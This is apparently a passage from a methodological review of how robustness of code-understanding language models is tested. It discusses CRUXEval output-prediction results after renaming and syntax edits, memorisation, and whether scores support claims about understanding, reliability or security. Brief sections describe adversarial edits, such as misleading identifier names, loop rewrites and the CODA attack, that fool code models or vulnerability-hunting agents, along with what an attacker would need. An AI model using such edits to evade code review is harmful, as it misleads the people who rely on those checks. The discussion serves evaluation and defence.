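The proof assumes that altering a name erases it completely, but the method as described changes only some of the characters, turning `env` into `enQv`, for example. A misleading name chosen by the attacker might therefore still be recognisable. Strictly, the guarantee applies to a version of the method that blanks names out completely.

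Even a correct proof of this kind couldn't cover loop edits, because a rewritten loop appears unchanged in every copy and can mislead the model each time. In defect detection, the vote reduced the success rate of CODA, an attack that changes both loops and names, from 44.39% to 11.70%. But this result is experimental and concerns one attack, and the entire reduction may come from disrupting CODA's names.

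### Ways to argue for coverage

The simplest way to argue that a test covers enough edits is to list the kinds of edit that matter for the claim and try each one. Lists are good at exposing omissions, such as the library changes missing from Asgari and colleagues' review. But the share of a list that a test covers depends on how finely the list is divided. Hooda and colleagues count eight distinct transformations in 11 earlier studies, though their table shows only six, whereas Asgari and colleagues count 121 in 45 studies. A test of six kinds of edit could therefore count as complete coverage by Hooda and colleagues' table, or as 5% coverage by Asgari and colleagues' count.

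A list of single edits also doesn't cover their combinations. *EditLord* (2025), a study of models that edit code, reports that single transformations rarely changed the output much, so the researchers applied each one wherever they could and combined them all. Testing every combination is rarely possible, since 121 transformations give 14,520 ordered pairs.

Developers can directly test whether a model's robustness extends to untried edits by training or tuning it on some kinds of edit and measuring it on others. The result is most informative when the held-out kinds are very different from the rest. If a model has trained on inserted comments, its success on deleted comments is little evidence that it can handle rewritten loops, so holding out a whole category at a time is safer. Even then, the tester is assuming that edits nobody thought of resemble the held-out ones.

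To support claims about ordinary use, testers could sample real edits instead of listing the kinds to test. They could draw changes at random from projects' histories, keep those that preserve the correct answer, and apply them to the test programs. The score would then estimate how well the model handles such edits, including kinds that no researcher has named. Risse and Böhme's patches show that collecting developers' edits on a large scale is feasible, although those edits were meant to change the answer.

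A random sample will mostly miss rare edits. If one edit in 1,000 is of a particular kind, a sample of 500 has a 61% chance of containing none. This hardly affects an average over ordinary edits, but an attacker can use that rare kind every time.

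## What a robustness score shows about understanding, reliability and security

Researchers who report a score on edited programs usually also draw conclusions about whether the model understands what programs do, whether developers can rely on it, or whether it would withstand an attacker. Each conclusion rests on premises that the score can't establish, and each needs its own perturbation set.

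In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr tested 14 models on output prediction. Two leading models scored equally on the original programs but reacted very differently to the same edits, and it is hard to say what this difference means.

### Equal before the edits, far apart after them

The original programs came from CRUXEval, a benchmark of 800 short Python functions, each paired with an input. The model Code Llama wrote the functions. Spiess and colleagues made two sets of variants. For the first, they used four syntax transformations from NatGen: swapping operands, swapping the branches of an `if` statement, exchanging `for` and `while` loops, and inserting dead code. For the second, they renamed all identifiers, drawing the new names from 50 large Python projects and picking common names more often. In the pricing function, `total` might become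 `path`, a common name that developers don't use for a running total.

None of NatGen's transformations had passed inspection by Hort and colleagues, so these variants needed checking. Spiess and colleagues ran each one on its test input and confirmed that the output had not changed, which is enough for output prediction.

These are the results for six of the models:

| Model | Original | Renaming | Syntax edits |
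|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24% | 75.75% | 76.40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24% | 98.37% | 95.79% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20% | 93.88% | 87.92% |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.63% | 66.13% | 57.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 66.13% | 61.25% | 61.66% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 42.63% | 40.50% | 42.98% |

Syntax edits lowered accuracy for 11 of the 14 models. Renaming lowered it for all 14, by an average of 4.3 points, or 2.8 if GPT-5.2 is excluded. Gemini 3 Pro's loss was small and not statistically significant.

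The three strongest models date from August to December 2025, and OpenAI already recommends GPT-5.5 over GPT-5.2 on its *GPT-5.2* model page. The scores are therefore for models that are about a year old.

### Changing the input instead of the program

Spiess and colleagues also tested models on unchanged programs with new inputs, using 684 CRUXEval programs and ten new inputs for each. For example, changing the prices from 3 and 4 to 5 and 9 makes the pricing function return 15 instead of 8. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.12% to 79.61%, while GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 3 Pro stayed within 0.3 percentage points of their original scores.

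The term "robustness" is also used for a different property, measured by tests in which each new input has its own correct answer. A model that kept its old answer on these tests would usually be wrong. The tests are closer to measuring ordinary accuracy on new questions, and "consistency across inputs" would be a clearer name for the property. A reader who learns only that GPT-5.2 "lost 20 points of robustness" can't tell whether rewritten code or new questions caused the loss.

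For a claim about understanding, though, this test is at least as relevant as renaming. Someone who knows what a function does can say what it returns for other inputs, which they couldn't do from a memorised answer alone.

GPT-5.2 got all ten inputs right for only 56.14% of programs, which Spiess and colleagues find concerning. If each prediction had an independent 79.61% chance of being right, the figure would be about 10%. If the model got either all ten inputs right or all ten wrong for each program, the figure would be 79.61%. The actual result lies between the two, so the errors cluster in certain programs.

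### What a claim about understanding assumes

A drop in accuracy shows a lack of understanding only if four premises hold:

- The edits leave the correct answer unchanged.
- The variants are no harder to work out than the originals.
- The model worked out its answers to the originals instead of remembering them.
- The settings, prompt and answer format let the model use the ability it has.

Naturalness is not among them, so odd names are fair in a test of whether a model can follow the code.

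We can conclude from a stable score that a model understands code only if we also assume that no shortcut would produce the same score. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives an example. A model was asked for the output of a Java program with a method called `binomialCoefficient`. It recognised the name and applied the textbook formula instead of following the code. The answer was right, but the model would have given the same answer if the code had contained a bug.

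The perturbation set for this claim should therefore contain label-preserving edits to unfamiliar programs, and these edits should not make the programs harder. It also needs edits that change the correct answer. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) goes further and changes the language, for instance by telling the model that `+` means subtraction. A model that relies on the operator's usual meaning will then answer incorrectly.

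### Other explanations for GPT-5.2's drop

Spiess and colleagues used each leading model's default settings because developers often do, but this meant comparing a model that reasoned at length with one that didn't. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives the model's default reasoning effort as "none", so it answers without first working through the problem. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the default for Gemini 3 Pro as "high".

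This may also explain why GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, did better than GPT-5.2. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano is a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it less prone to overfitting. A simpler explanation is that Nano was reasoning, since OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* gives medium reasoning effort as that family's default. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) also found that GPT-5.2 did worse than a smaller model when it wasn't reasoning. On ambiguous words such as "this" and "here", GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy was 0.156 without reasoning, below GPT-5 mini's at every setting, and 0.942 at the highest reasoning effort.

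Other evidence on code supports the same conclusion. *TREAT* (2025) tested output prediction after structural edits and after misleading comments, print statements and hints. Seven models with reasoning switched on lost an average of 4.6% in performance, and GPT-5 lost nothing. Nine models that answered directly lost 21.5%. Because the two groups contain different models, reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

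A cleaner comparison changes only the effort setting of one model. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), moving GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low effort raised its accuracy on logic problems by 20.6 points and its consistency across equivalent versions by 16.8. But in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), simulated typing errors hurt GPT-5.4's performance more with reasoning than without it. Neither study used code, and Spiess and colleagues' paper doesn't include the obvious experiment of running GPT-5.2 on their variants at high effort.

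The answer format also matters. CRUXEval's prompt requires a literal value with no extra information, so GPT-5.2 couldn't write out its steps in the reply either. The format had the largest effect on inputs that crash the program, which Spiess and colleagues collected separately. GPT-5.2 named the right error in 14.77% of these cases. When the prompt mentioned errors and included an example, accuracy rose to 80.58%. Most of the original failures therefore came from a prompt that seemed to rule out the correct answer.

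A related experiment suggests that GPT-5.2 had memorised part of the benchmark. Spiess and colleagues added instructions about types and errors to the prompt and tested the models on the original programs and inputs, none of which raise errors. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.12% to 76.17%, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano improved slightly. GPT-5.2 wrongly predicted an error in about 4% of the cases it had previously got right, which explains only a small part of the fall.

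GPT-5.2 scored between 75% and 80% when the syntax, the names, the input or the prompt was changed, and 99% only when all four were as published. The most likely explanation is that it had memorised many of the published answers, and that 75% to 80% is roughly what it can score without reasoning. CRUXEval came out in 2024 and GPT-5.2's training knowledge runs to August 2025, so the benchmark could have been in its training data. The same is true of Gemini 3 Pro, but a model that works through each program depends less on memorised answers. These results don't prove memorisation, since the longer prompt may have lowered GPT-5.2's score in some other way.

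Harder code can explain only part of the accuracy that models lose when programs are edited. Across all 14 models, accuracy averaged 58.54% when running the program involved at most one decision, such as a loop check, and 33.65% when it involved 28 or more. An edit that adds steps can therefore lower accuracy just by making the program harder. But renaming adds no steps, and it lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy as much as the syntax edits did.

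The drop is real and matters to anyone who uses GPT-5.2 this way. But at least two premises for a claim about understanding are doubtful. The results are stronger evidence that the 99% was a poor measure of ability than that GPT-5.2 can't understand these programs.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tried to assess understanding more directly in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* The paper first appeared in May 2025, and a later version added GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. They asked nine models to explain their output predictions for 479 programs from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Experts who didn't know which model had written each explanation then judged whether each correct answer rested on sound reasoning.

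One function checks whether a string consists of the first letters of a list of words. Given the words "an" and "apple" and the string "a", it returns `False` because the first letters are "aa". CodeGemma predicted `False`, but its explanation gave the acronym as "an apple". An ordinary accuracy score would count the prediction as correct.

Such lucky answers made up 55.1% of Llama 3.2's correct answers, 44.7% of CodeGemma's and 10.3% of Qwen2.5-Coder's. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, the figure was 0.2%. An explanation doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but these results are still better evidence about understanding than accuracy alone.

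The experts judged only the original programs, however. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska tested robustness separately by applying five transformations to LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval and counting correct answers. Their renaming results on CRUXEval are the reverse of those from Spiess and colleagues:

| Study | GPT-5.2, original | GPT-5.2, renamed | Gemini 3, original | Gemini 3, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
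| Spiess and colleagues | 99.24% | 75.75% | 99.24% | 98.37% |
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska | 86.0% | 87.0% | 76.8% | 66.2% |

Their procedure differed in several ways. The new names were random strings such as `eAJMfVcq`, and each variant contained only one edit. The prompt asked for an explanation, and a model that answered wrongly could try again, up to five times. Each program had up to two variants, which may have given a model two chances to get it right. A conclusion about which model understands names better would therefore depend on which study a reader chose.

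The headline drop of up to 70 points comes from loop unrolling, which moves the last one or two passes of a loop to after the loop. Gemini 3's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 100% to 29.6%. But all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original scores, even though those scores ranged from 32.6% to 100%. A real weakness would hardly lower the best and worst models' scores by such similar proportions.

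A likelier explanation is that the transformation applied to only about 30% of the programs and the rest counted as failures. In that case, even a perfect model would have scored about 30%. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't report how many programs each edit applied to, so this explanation is unconfirmed. It can't explain Gemini 3's fall to 68.1% after renaming on LiveCodeBench, because GPT-5.2 scored 98.5% on the same test, so nearly all the programs must have had renamed versions.

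They conclude that current models lack stable, semantically grounded understanding and that larger models won't solve the problem. That goes well beyond the evidence, especially for the two models whose reasoning the experts almost always found sound.

### The same drop as a sign of memorisation

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, use perturbations to look for memorisation. As a question is changed more and more, they expect a model's performance to drop suddenly if it has memorised the answer and gradually if it has learned the general pattern. To illustrate this, they altered a Shakespeare poem and a recent BBC text little by little and had GPT-4o complete them. Its performance collapsed on the poem but declined slowly on the BBC text.

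For tasks that start from code, they rename more and more variables to random strings. For tasks that start from a written request, they use paraphrases that move further and further from the original. If sⱼ is the model's average score at level j of editing, then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_j\,(s_j - s_{j+1})$$

A model with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2 has a sensitivity of 0.6. Another with scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 also ends at 0.2, but its sensitivity is only 0.2 because its score falls by 0.2 at each step.

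Djiré and colleagues tested eight open models on 19 benchmarks. StarCoder's sensitivity was about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, which they take as a sign of possible memorisation. Sensitivity was only 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J, the collection of Java bugs that Le-Cong and colleagues used, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair benchmarks. It stayed below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security patches. Researchers had suspected that models had memorised Defects4J and CVEFixes, but Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to generalise instead.

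They acknowledge that neither result is conclusive. High sensitivity can also mean that the model lacks the knowledge to solve the edited problem. Low sensitivity can occur if the training data repeated an example so often that the model tolerates small changes to it. In vulnerability detection, a model that gave every function the same label would also have a sensitivity of zero.

To tell memorisation from a lack of understanding, testers need a comparison with code the model can't have seen, like the newer issues Chen and colleagues used. They can also look for the memorised answer directly, as Le and colleagues did. Spiess and colleagues could count how often GPT-5.2's wrong answers on new inputs match the output for the original input.

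### What developers need to know

A robustness score shows that developers can rely on a model only if the test task resembles their work, the variants are about as common in the test as in their code, and they use the same model with similar settings and prompts. The accuracy must also be high enough for the job. For this purpose, the right perturbation set is a representative sample of ordinary code, and the right measure is usually average accuracy.

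The accuracy that remains after the edits matters more for this claim than the size of the drop. Syntax edits barely affected Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B, but it was wrong on more than half of the programs with or without them. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop of all 14 models, but a developer would be better off choosing it over Qwen, because its worst score, 75.75%, was far higher than Qwen's 42.63% on the original programs.

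Spiess and colleagues ask how far developers can rely on a model's predictions while debugging. They answer this only in part, because CRUXEval's functions are short and synthetic, and developers don't give variables common names at random. Their experiments with prompts may be more useful to developers. If one extra instruction can raise a model's success at predicting errors from 15% to 81%, a test of reliability should also vary the prompt.

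The mix of edits can matter just as much. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) tested program repair with eight transformations. Renaming local variables reduced the share of bugs that models could fix within ten attempts by 50.5% to 57.31%, while renaming parameters slightly helped two of the models. The paper excludes one transformation from its main claims because it applied to only seven programs.

Even a choice between tools can depend on how robustness is tested. In Le-Cong and colleagues' study, natural edits alone erased RewardRepair's lead over Incoder. Mahmud and colleagues found that the ranking of models by robustness changed with the agent framework.

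### What an attacker would have to find

Showing that an attacker can fool a model takes one valid variant that this attacker could submit and that produces the error they want. Showing that the model resists the attacker requires much more:

- The perturbation set includes everything the attacker could submit, including newly written code if they aren't limited to editing.
- A proof covers the whole set, or the search was at least as thorough as the attacker's would be.
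- The test covers the complete system, including any clean-up step and human review.
- The model rarely makes the error the attacker wants on unedited code, since the attacker could otherwise submit that code as it is.

Gemini 3 Pro's 98.37% on renamed programs meets none of these conditions, and Spiess and colleagues don't present it as a security result. The new names were random, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would perform in the worst case, even for renaming.

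Security experiments often leave out the attacker described in their threat model, but a failure in such a test can still be informative. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that natural edits confuse agents looking for security flaws. An attacker could presumably make the same edits, which would be less likely than strange code to alarm a reviewer.

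### Rewording one claim

Spiess and colleagues conclude that "even frontier models lack robustness on the output prediction task". This is too broad even for their own data, in which Gemini 3 Pro lost less than one point after renaming. "Frontier models" should name the model, its release date and its settings. "Robustness" should give way to the edit and the two scores, along with how the testers chose and checked the variants. For renaming, the claim could read:

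GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, correctly predicted the outputs of 99.24% of the short Python functions in CRUXEval, but only 75.75% after testers renamed all the identifiers. The testers drew the new names at random from 50 Python projects, favouring common names, and did not search for names that would make the model fail. They ran each renamed function on its test input to confirm that its output had not changed. They used CRUXEval's standard prompt and the default API settings, under which GPT-5.2 does not reason before answering.

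Other researchers can check this version of the claim, which does not cover understanding, everyday reliability or attackers. If they repeated the test and GPT-5.2 scored 95% on the renamed functions, that result would contradict the claim. If it scored 95% only with reasoning switched on, the claim would still be true, but developers would know they could avoid most of the problem by switching reasoning on.
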